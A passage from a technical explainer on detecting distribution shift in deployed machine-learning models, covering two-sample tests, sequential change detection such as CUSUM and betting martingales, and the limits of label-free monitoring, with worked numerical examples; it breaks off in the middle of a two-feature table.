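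With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. If the classifier flagged 10% of both groups, it would flag 10% of images no matter how common pneumonia became. With many classes, the matrix may not be invertible because the classifier never predicts some rare class. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the softmax probabilities in that case, since a rare class's probability can rise without becoming the highest.

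Detecting a shift takes fewer images when the classifier is more accurate. At the usual target, detecting the rise from 17% to 24% takes roughly 600 images if the old rate is known exactly. With a perfect classifier, the rate would rise from 10% to 20%, and detecting that would take about 210 images. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed half of the fives from the source data. A test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the raw images, and its power rose as they trained the classifier further.

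For other kinds of shift, a change in the predictions still proves that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can change without affecting the predictions. A new scanner might make the classifier flag more healthy patients in the same month that pneumonia becomes rarer, leaving the share of flagged images at 17%. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on softmax outputs worked well for a broad range of shifts.

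### Testing each feature separately

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the values of one feature in two samples. For each value z, let F_p(z) be the share of stored values that are at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for new values. The test uses the largest gap between them:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

The test raises an alarm when Z exceeds approximately √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(1/n + 1/m), where m is the number of stored inputs, n is the number of new inputs, and α is the permitted false-alarm probability.

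If a monitor runs this test on K features, the Bonferroni correction allows each test a false-alarm probability of only α/K. The table shows the effect for 500 stored and 500 new inputs, with α at 5%:

| Features tested | False-alarm probability per feature | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.086 |
| 32 | 0.16% | 0.120 |
| 768 | 0.0065% | 0.144 |

Suppose 61% of one feature's stored values are below 0.7, compared with 48% of its new values, and this gap of 0.13 is the largest. The monitor raises an alarm if it tests one feature or 32, but not if it tests all 768 numbers of an embedding.

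With the Bonferroni correction, the number of inputs needed to detect a gap of a given size grows slowly with the number of features tested. Testing 768 features requires about 2.8 times as many inputs as testing one. Separate tests are therefore a good choice when a shift affects only a few features. In the opening example, separate tests on the averages of the 3,072 features would need about 1,300 inputs instead of 11,400. But if a shift of the same overall size were spread evenly over all 3,072 features, each would move by only 0.003, and separate tests would be almost useless.

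The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is quick to compute and works for any continuous distribution, but it is poor at detecting rare anomalies. If a shift affects 1% of inputs, it cannot cause a gap of more than 0.01 between the samples' cumulative distributions, however extreme those inputs are. For a single feature, a gap of 0.01 raises an alarm only if each sample has at least about 37,000 inputs.

Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in the relation between features. For example, blood pressure may rise with age in the stored records but not in the new ones, even though each feature has exactly the same distribution as before. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes an experiment that changed how one feature in a simulated dataset depended on another. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two features did not detect the change. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures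 the difference between histograms, gave occasional alerts, but these also occurred before the change and did not correspond to its size.

Many monitors compare such a distance with a fixed threshold instead of running a test. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that threshold checks and distribution distances were among the most common techniques, while embedding comparisons were less common. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation.

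When the alarm threshold for a distance between old and new data is fixed, the probability of a false alarm depends on the sample size. The population stability index, a popular distance, divides a feature's range into bins and adds up (q_b − p_b) ln(q_b/p_b), where p_b and q_b are the shares of old and new values in bin b. A common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. With ten bins, a large reference sample and only 50 new inputs, the index averages about 9/50, or 0.18, by chance alone. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, applied the rule to census data with 14 features. With no shift, the rule raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 inputs a day, and on an average of 0.4 days out of 30 when there were 250.

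Tests have the opposite problem in very large samples, where they raise alarms for trivial changes. With a million inputs in each sample, a gap of 0.002 in a single feature is enough to raise an alarm. This may be why *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test mainly for samples of moderate size.

### Comparing predicted classes

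For predicted labels, which are categories and not quantities, the usual choice is the chi-squared test. It compares the observed count O in each class with the count E that one would expect if both samples had the same class frequencies:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E, summed over the classes in both samples.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 stored images into three classes of 700, 200 and 100, and 1,000 new images into classes of 660, 210 and 130. The expected counts in each sample are 680, 205 and 115, which gives an X² of 5.3. With three classes and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is 5.99, so the monitor raises no alarm. If both samples were twice as large and had the same proportions, X² would be 10.7 and the monitor would raise an alarm.

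The test takes very little compute and suits black-box shift detection well. It also works for other categorical data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes using it on the information stored with medical images, such as the patient's gender and the angle of the X-ray.

The test can miss shifts because predicted classes contain so little information. If the classifier's top probability falls from 0.98 to 0.60 on every image but the top class stays the same, X² does not change. The threshold is also unreliable when rare classes have very small expected counts.

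### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ determines how quickly it falls. If X and X′ are two old inputs and Y and Y′ two new ones, then

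MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where E stands for the average over all such pairs. If the distributions are the same, old and new inputs resemble each other as much as they resemble their own kind, and the MMD is zero.

If the stored values are 0 and 1, the new values are 2 and 3, and γ = 1, then the similarity within each sample is 0.368 and the average similarity between samples is 0.101. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.53.

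A permutation test shows whether such a value is unusually large. It pools the inputs, then repeatedly divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. If nothing has changed, the real division should give a typical MMD. There are only two other ways to divide the four values above into pairs, and they give −0.02 and −0.52. The real division gives the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3, and four inputs are too few to show a shift.

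The number of shuffles also sets a minimum p-value. With 100 shuffles the minimum is 1/101, and a false-alarm probability of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles. In one experiment on artificial data by Lu and colleagues, the MMD test gave a p-value of 0.016 for both a small and a large local difference, presumably because this was the lowest value possible.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Given enough data, the test can therefore detect any change in the features, including a change in the relation between them. But it requires a lot of computation because it compares every pair of inputs. With 2,000 stored and 1,000 new inputs, that is about 4.5 million pairs, and ten times as many inputs means a hundred times as many pairs. Rabanser and colleagues limited their kernel tests to 1,000 new inputs for this reason. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based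 Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) reduces the computation by approximating the similarities.

The result also depends on the kernel. Every pair of inputs has a similarity near 0 if γ is far too small and near 1 if it is far too large. A common rule sets γ to the median distance between inputs. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) found in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that this rule gave the highest power when the data were normally distributed. For a distribution with heavier tails, much larger values of γ worked better.

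A test run with default settings can miss a shift that other tests detect. When Singh raised the ages in the census data by up to 20 years, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected the change on up to 90% of days, while MMD with a default Gaussian kernel almost never did. Only one of the 14 features shifted, which favours testing each feature separately. Unscaled features may also have contributed. Singh does not list scaling among the preparation steps, and the dataset includes a statistical weight with values in the hundreds of thousands. Without scaling, this weight would dominate the distances that MMD relies on and make a 20-year difference in age negligible.

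Even a well-chosen bandwidth is not enough if the data have different shapes in different regions. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) constructed two distributions, each with nine clusters in the same places. The clusters were round in one distribution and stretched in various directions in the other. A Gaussian kernel needed many inputs to distinguish them because it measures distance the same way everywhere. A kernel provided by a neural network needed fewer inputs. The researchers trained the network on part of the data and ran the test on the rest to keep the false-alarm probability valid.

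MMD can lose power as the number of features grows. Many researchers once believed otherwise, and Reddi and colleagues trace this belief partly to experiments that made the problem easier as they added features. If a shift moves every feature by 1, each new feature adds evidence, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the number of features. Reddi and colleagues instead moved only one feature, which keeps the divergence constant. Power then fell as they added features, for every bandwidth they tried. Much as in the opening example, every feature adds noise to the distances but only one adds signal.

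More data can make up for this. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and Póczos, 2014) showed that a faster version of MMD detects a mean shift of constant relative size with power approaching 100% if the number of inputs grows faster than the number of features. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) showed that the number of inputs and the number of features together determine which kinds of difference MMD can detect.

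### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

A monitor can also learn from the data what has changed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, do this with an ordinary classifier. They label the stored inputs 0 and an equal number of new inputs 1, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the labels can't be predicted from the inputs, and the accuracy on n held-out inputs approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

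Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 540 of 1,000 held-out inputs. The standard error is 0.0158, so an accuracy of 54% is 2.5 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.006. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against treating accuracy as a measure of evidence, because it is typically close to 50% even when the evidence for a difference is strong. For example, with 10,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of 52% would be four standard errors above chance.

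Lu and colleagues relate a classifier's accuracy to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The best possible classifier's accuracy exceeds 50% by half this distance. A real classifier may fall short, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the shift. A result near 50% can mean little has changed or the classifier is poor. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) adds that the result depends on the type of classifier, so it is hard to calculate in advance how much data the test needs.

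The main drawback is the extra data needed for training. In the worked example, the best possible accuracy is 53.5%, and reaching the usual target takes about 1,900 new held-out inputs and as many stored ones. If training uses the same number again, the monitor needs about 3,800 new inputs in total. Averaging the right score would take about 1,210 new inputs with an equally large reference sample, but the designer would have to know which score to average.

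Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible classifier can find complicated differences but needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. A simple classifier needs less training data but misses more differences. Logistic regression, for example, looks for a single direction along which old and new inputs differ, so it would miss a change that only made the values more spread out. In Singh's experiments, a monitor of this type detected the shift on at most 46% of days.

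Comparing the classifier's average scores on old and new inputs, instead of measuring its accuracy, avoids part of the data loss. As Liu and colleagues point out, accuracy counts a confident answer and a near guess the same. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) applies a small classifier to embeddings and measures its AUROC, which also takes the order of the scores into account, on held-out data.

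Unlike the other tests, a classifier also helps staff start looking for the cause. Rabanser and colleagues suggest showing staff the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. These may reveal that the difference is trivial. For example, a classifier could reach almost perfect accuracy because a software update added a thin border to every new image.

### Narrow and broad measures

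*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a trade-off that affects any measure chosen in advance. A narrow measure, such as the average brightness of an image, is sensitive to the shift its designer expected but may miss others. A broad measure, such as MMD on embeddings, can detect many kinds of shift but is less sensitive to each.

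In the worked example, the features are 32 independent numbers and a shift moves their mean by 0.18 in some direction. A test for a shift in exactly that direction needs 605 inputs. If the test's direction is off by 60 degrees, it picks up only half of the shift and needs four times as many inputs, or about 2,400. A test in a random direction would typically pick up less than a fifth of the shift and need around 19,000 inputs, and half the time its direction would point away from the shift. The sum of squares over all 32 features needs about 1,600 inputs whatever the direction of the shift.

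Zhou and colleagues address this trade-off with monitors that learn which features to track as data arrive. A simpler option is to run a narrow test and a broad test together, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001. The narrow test then needs about 660 inputs instead of 605, and the broad test about 1,700 instead of 1,600. With less than 10% more data, the pair detects the expected shift almost as quickly as the narrow test alone and can still detect other shifts.

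Some monitors already run several measures side by side. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, uses MMD, the related energy distance, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Almansour and Tonguz compared free software libraries, and their results suggest that a single default may be risky. In windows of only 16 aerial photographs, the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, detected the new collection consistently, while a monitor based on the Hellinger distance rarely did. The ranking is uncertain because they counted alarms only in shifted windows, where a detector prone to false alarms also scores well. They also found that a detector's performance could change with the image network or the collection, so it would help to try several detectors on examples of the shifts that seem most likely.

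## Monitoring a continuous stream without too many false alarms

A two-sample test limits the probability of a false alarm in a single comparison, but a deployed monitor repeats the comparison every day, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the input distribution never changes and the monitor runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on each day's inputs. If the days are independent, the probability of n days without a false alarm is 0.95^n, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days. A stricter test only delays the problem, since even at a rate of 0.1% per day the probability reaches 31% after a year.

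Testing one growing sample after every new input also raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes and calculated a lower limit for the true rate of "yes" that should be wrong 10% of the time. The limit met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they rechecked it after every outcome, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

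One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability α among all future tests, for example by giving the test on day i a probability of 6α/(π²i²). These probabilities add up to α over an infinite number of days. If α is 5%, the probability is 3% on day 1, 0.0034% on day 30 and about 0.00002% on day 365. To reach 90% power, the test on day 365 needs 4.7 times as many inputs as an ordinary 5% test.

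Separate daily tests also ignore evidence from earlier days. A shift that produces a z-score of 1.5 every day for a week may never trigger a test with a threshold of 3.09, although the seven days together give a z-score of about 4. Sequential tests accumulate evidence across inputs.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. After each input, the test adds the log likelihood ratio, ln[q(x)/p(x)], to a running sum. It concludes that the data come from q if the sum reaches an upper limit, or from p if the sum reaches a lower limit. Otherwise, it takes another input.

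For a false-alarm probability α and a probability β of missing the shift, Wald's approximate limits are ln[(1 − β)/α] and ln[β/(1 − α)]. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, these are 6.8 and −2.3. In the worked example, where a shift raises every score by 0.18 standard deviations, each shifted input adds 0.0158 to the sum on average. The test needs about 370 inputs on average if the data have shifted and 145 if they have not. A test with a fixed sample size needs 605 in both cases. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer inputs on average in either case.

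However, the test assumes that all inputs come from the same distribution, whereas a monitored stream usually starts out normal and changes later. Removing the lower limit, so that the test never stops to accept "no shift", does not solve this, because the sum falls by 0.0158 for each normal input and stands at about −158 after 10,000 of them. It would then take 10,000 shifted inputs just to bring the sum back to zero.

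### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method, now known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), that never lets the sum fall below zero:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + ln[q(x_n)/p(x_n)]), starting from S_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when S_n reaches a threshold h. The table shows a short run with a larger shift, of one standard deviation, for which the log likelihood ratio is x − 0.5. The shift begins at input 6, and the threshold is 4. The last column is for the Shiryaev–Roberts method, described below.

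| Input | Score | Log likelihood ratio | Plain sum | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 56 |
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 52 |
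| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 261 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at input 10, the fifth shifted input. About one normal input in 56 scores above 2.1, the highest score here, so no single input would have justified an alarm. The final value of 4.3 is the sum of the log likelihood ratios for inputs 6 to 10. In general, the CUSUM value measures the evidence for a shift that began at whichever past input makes that evidence strongest, so the designer doesn't have to know when the shift will come.

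The average run length is the expected number of inputs before a false alarm when nothing changes. In this example it is about 340, and the average delay after a shift is about eight inputs. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 increases the run length to about 930 but adds only two inputs to the delay. Run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while delay grows in proportion to it, which leads to a simple first-order rule:

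delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D(q‖p),

where D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per shifted input. For the worked example with a run length of 10,000, this gives 9.21/0.0158, or about 580 inputs. A run length of 100 million would only double the delay.

The rule is accurate only for extremely long run lengths, and it is too pessimistic here. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, would give CUSUM a run length of nearly 800,000. Each input adds so little evidence that the sum moves slowly, so 10,000 normal inputs give it few separate chances to climb that high. A more exact approximation gives a threshold of about 4.9 for a run length of 10,000, with an average delay of about 260 inputs.

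CUSUM also detects a shift sooner than testing one window after another. With windows of 605 inputs and a false-alarm probability of 0.001 per window, a false alarm occurs once in 605,000 inputs on average. If the shift is equally likely to start anywhere in a window, the average delay is about 770 inputs. CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate takes about 520. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites proofs that no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay, provided the designer knows both p and q.

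That condition rarely holds. If the true shift in the worked example is half the size the designer assumed, the log likelihood ratios average zero after the shift, and the sum reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation. The average delay rises from about 260 inputs to about 830.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts recursion

The Shiryaev–Roberts method works with likelihood ratios instead of their logarithms:

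R_n = (R_{n−1} + 1) × q(x_n)/p(x_n), starting from R_0 = 0.

R_n is the sum of the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point of the shift, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. In the table, a CUSUM threshold of 4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^4, or 55. Shiryaev–Roberts passes 55 at input 8, two inputs before CUSUM's alarm. With the same threshold, it can never be slower than CUSUM, but its run length is shorter, at roughly 100 inputs compared with 340.

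The method's practical advantage is that its threshold is easy to choose. When nothing has changed, the expected value of R_n is exactly n, so a threshold of A gives an average run length of at least A. Setting a CUSUM threshold that is not needlessly high requires simulation or an approximation like the one above.

### Testing by betting

Both methods require the designer to specify q. A more flexible approach measures evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against "no shift". Before each input arrives, the gambler chooses a payoff for every possible result. The payoff can't be negative, and its average must not exceed 1 if there is no shift. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by the payoff for the result that occurs.

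For example, if p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a bet that pays 1.5 − p per unit staked returns 1 on average. A p-value of 0.05 turns one unit into 1.45, and one of 0.9 turns it into 0.60. The gambler profits in the long run only if small p-values come up more often than an even spread would produce.

When nothing has changed, the gambler's expected wealth after the next bet is never more than the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a supermartingale. According to Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. To see why, suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 1,000. No stopping rule can make the bets profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. It would be above 1 if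 the probability of reaching 1,000 were above 0.001.

A monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α is therefore anytime-valid. The threshold is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5% and 1,000 for 0.1%, however long the monitor runs. The gambler may change strategy in response to past inputs, as long as each bet is fixed before the next input arrives. A poor strategy delays detection but does not raise the false-alarm probability.

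The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is a fair bet, because its average under p is 1. No other bet makes the logarithm of wealth grow faster after the shift. In the worked example, wealth takes about 440 inputs to reach 1,000 if the shift is there from the start (ln(1,000)/0.0158).

The gambler can do almost as well with a much simpler bet if it is the right size. In the worked example, the average p-value falls from 0.50 to 0.45, so a payoff of 1.5 − p averages 1.05. But log wealth grows by only about 0.007 per input, because large bets lose too much on normal-looking inputs. With a smaller bet, whose payoff is 1 + 0.6(0.5 − p), log wealth grows by about 0.015 per input.

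### Conformal test martingales

The gambler still needs p-values that are uniform and independent when nothing has changed. As Bates and colleagues showed, p-values calculated from one fixed reference sample are correlated. In 2003 Vladimir Vovk and colleagues found a way around this, which is to rank each new score among all the scores so far, including itself. The conformal p-value of the nth score is

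p_n = (number of higher scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the equal scores include the new one. If 29 of the first 999 scores are higher than the 1,000th and none are equal to it, the p-value lies between 0.029 and 0.030.

The method assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The newest score is then equally likely to have any rank, regardless of the ranks that earlier scores had on arrival. The p-values are therefore exactly uniform and independent, even though the designer knows nothing about p. A conformal test martingale is the wealth of a gambler who bets on these p-values.

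*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the Simple Jumper strategy, which divides the wealth among three accounts: one for bets on small p-values, one for bets on large ones and one that isn't bet. Before each input, the strategy takes 1% of the wealth in every account and shares it out equally, so that no account is empty when its bets start to win. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* demonstrates a jumper strategy in free software, along with a strategy that estimates the whole distribution of the p-values. The second strategy can respond to more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period.

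Vovk and colleagues tested the Simple Jumper on models that predict the quality of white wine from its chemistry. They fed in 1,000 white wines, then switched to red, with an alarm threshold of 100. The median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on the model and the score. The fastest score was the distance to the nearest wine in the training data, which requires no quality labels. The slowest was one model's absolute error, and at least a quarter of the runs using it raised no alarm. Using the same model's signed error cut the median delay to 156, presumably because most of its errors on red wine had the same sign.

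Exchangeability is a stronger condition than the absence of harmful change. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, and a street camera's images alternate between day and night, so these streams are not exchangeable even when the model works perfectly. The gambler's wealth can then grow large without any shift in the usual sense. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding inputs in shuffled batches, which removes patterns within each batch but not differences between batches.

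### Starting a new bet at every step

A gambler who bets throughout a long period without a shift usually loses almost everything. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the Simple Jumper's median final wealth after a million normal inputs was 10^−1720. Its expected wealth is still exactly 1, because in extremely rare runs it becomes enormous. When a shift occurs, the gambler must win back the losses before the wealth can approach the alarm threshold. Page solved this problem for the sum of log likelihood ratios.

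*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the delay in detecting a shift is almost certain to be at least about 9% as long as the quiet period before it, if that period is long. After a million normal inputs, the delay would be at least about 90,000 inputs.

Shin and colleagues solve the problem with e-detectors, which start a new bet at every step, so a bet that begins just after the shift has no earlier losses to recover. Zhou and colleagues describe this as starting a new game with one unit of wealth at each input. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up the wealth from all the games, and the CUSUM version takes the largest wealth from any single game.

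An e-detector is any nonnegative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

when nothing has changed, for every rule that decides when to stop. Here τ is the stopping time and E stands for the expected value. By time τ, the gambler has put in τ units and cannot expect to hold more than that. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, then M_τ is at least 1/α at a false alarm, so the expected time until one occurs must also be at least 1/α.

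The proof does not require a known q, or even a single p. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They wanted to detect a rise in the average margin from −1 or lower to above 1. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than 12 regular seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

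For images and text, the difficulty is knowing what payoff to expect when nothing has changed. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a stored calibration set. Their guarantee on the run length becomes exact only as that set grows without limit, but they report good control of the run length in practice with as few as 30 stored examples.

### Two guarantees against false alarms

A monitor can guarantee a long average run length or a small probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that a monitor with a finite average run length can't offer the second guarantee, because it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

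The first false alarm can come long before or after the average run length. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first input half the time, and otherwise at input 20,000, has an average run length of about 10,000. Real detectors are less extreme, but the timing of their false alarms still varies widely. Vovk and colleagues simulated a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of one million. The average time to a false alarm was 1.125 million inputs, but a quarter of the alarms came before input 320,000 and another quarter after 1.56 million. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for their own detectors, a guaranteed average run length of γ limits the probability of a false alarm within the first m inputs to at most m/γ. A guaranteed average of one million therefore allows at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100,000 inputs.

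The second guarantee is stricter, and its price is a longer delay. A gambler can still start a new bet at every step, but all the bets must share a single unit of wealth. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas divide it so that the bet starting at input k receives

1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k).

The bet that starts at input 10,000 receives about a millionth of the unit. To reach 1,000, the threshold for a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, it must grow by a factor of about 850 million. In the worked example, this takes about 1,300 shifted inputs, even with the best possible bets. For the bet that starts at input one million, it takes about 1,650. With the first guarantee, the delay doesn't depend on how long the quiet period lasted.

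Sharing the unit this way still works far better than making one continuous bet. In Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, it shortened the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the shifts that occurred latest. Liu and colleagues, who use a similar division, prove that under the second guarantee the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the designer knows p and q.

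A long average run length is suitable when staff can easily check each alarm and then reset the monitor. Vovk and colleagues propose using such a detector to decide when to retrain a model, where a false alarm only causes the model to be retrained too soon. They note that the unpredictable timing may still be a problem if retraining has to be planned far ahead.

Keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm small is better when an alarm has serious consequences, such as the withdrawal of a medical device, or when an organisation runs many monitors. With 1,000 monitors that each have an average run length of 1,000 days, staff would face about one false alarm a day. If each monitor instead had a 0.1% probability of ever raising a false alarm, staff could expect at most one in total, however many years the monitors ran.

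### Reference contamination

Conformal p-values become less sensitive to a shift as time passes, because each new score joins the pool with which later scores are compared. As shifted scores fill the pool, new ones look less unusual. In the worked example, the average p-value drops from 0.50 to 0.45 just after the shift. If the shift came after 1,000 normal inputs, then 1,000 inputs later half the pool consists of shifted scores and the average p-value is back up to 0.475. The evidence per input depends on the square of the difference from 0.50, so it has fallen to a quarter of its original value.

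The total evidence a gambler can expect from the shift is therefore limited. For a small shift, it approaches the number of normal inputs before the shift multiplied by the divergence, however long the monitor runs. With 400 normal inputs, the limit is 400 × 0.0158, or 6.3, but a wealth of 1,000 requires 6.9. If the monitor hasn't raised an alarm by the time the evidence fades, it probably never will. In one of Vovk and colleagues' wine experiments, for example, the wealth stopped growing about 900 wines after the switch to red.

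Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that early shifts are the easiest to miss, since there are few normal inputs to outnumber the shifted ones. No choice of bets can remove this difficulty completely, because a stream that shifts after input 100 differs from one that followed the new distribution all along only in its first 100 inputs. If the designer doesn't know the pre-shift distribution p, those 100 inputs are the only evidence that the distribution was ever different.

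Storing a fixed reference sample stops the contamination. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) build a betting test around such a sample in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. But the size of the stored sample limits the test's power, as it does for a single test. Kuang and Xia prove that, for bell curves like those in the worked example, such a limit applies to every monitor whose false-alarm guarantee must hold for every possible p, even if the monitor runs for ever.

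A rolling baseline, such as the previous day's inputs, is contaminated more completely. Suppose a camera lens slowly gathers dirt and the average score rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, with 1,000 inputs a day. The expected z-score for a comparison with the previous day is only 0.22. At a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per day, the monitor has about a 19% chance of raising any alarm in 100 days, compared with 10% if nothing had changed. By then the average score has risen by one standard deviation. A comparison with 1,000 inputs stored before the drift began would have a 92% chance of raising an alarm on day 20 alone.

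A fixed baseline keeps raising alarms about changes that staff have already examined and accepted, such as a new season or a new group of users. To avoid this, the monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to mild covariate shifts but still checks for changes in the relation between inputs and labels and for inputs far outside the original range. A simpler option is to keep the fixed baseline and replace it only after someone has checked that the model still works on the new data.

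## Shifts that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal

Every method described so far looks for a change in the inputs. But a concept shift can change the correct labels while the inputs keep the same distribution. A monitor without labels then gets no evidence of the shift, however long it runs.

The proof takes a few lines. Let X stand for all the inputs in a window, or in a stream of any length, and let T(X) be any statistic of those inputs. The monitor raises an alarm when T(X) falls in some set A. Whether this happens depends only on X, so the probability of an alarm depends only on the distribution of X. If the shift leaves that distribution unchanged, then

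P(alarm after the shift) = P(alarm with no shift).

The power of the test therefore equals its false-alarm probability for any number of inputs. In the earlier worked example, d would be zero, so the expected z-score, d√n, would be zero for every n.

The proof covers any statistic of the inputs, however complicated. This includes a classifier's predictions, its confidence and its disagreement with a second classifier, since all three are functions of the inputs. The proof also covers CUSUM and betting tests, because the time of the first alarm is a statistic of the stream.

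Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a more general bound that also applies when the inputs change slightly. Let δ be the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the n inputs with and without the shift. The power of any test can exceed its false-alarm probability by at most δ. For example, with δ = 0.1 and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the power is at most 15%. If the inputs are independent and each one's distribution has changed slightly, δ grows towards 1 as n increases, which is why accumulating weak signals works for covariate shift. If the input distribution has not changed, δ is zero for every n, so no test's power can exceed its false-alarm probability.

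For a shift to be undetectable without labels, the joint distribution of all the inputs must stay the same, not just the distribution of each one. During an outbreak, patients with the same symptoms might arrive in clusters without becoming more common over the year. Each record would have the same distribution as before, but a monitor could still detect the clustering.

### A two-feature example

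Suppose a hospital records two features of each patient, high temperature and fast pulse. The old diagnostic criteria required only one of these signs, but the new criteria require both. The same kinds of patients keep arriving in the same proportions.

| High temperature | Fast pulse | Share of patients | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | Healthy | Healthy |
| Yes | No | 20% | Ill | Healthy |
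| No | Yes | 20% | Ill | Healthy |
| Yes | Yes | 10% | Ill | Ill |

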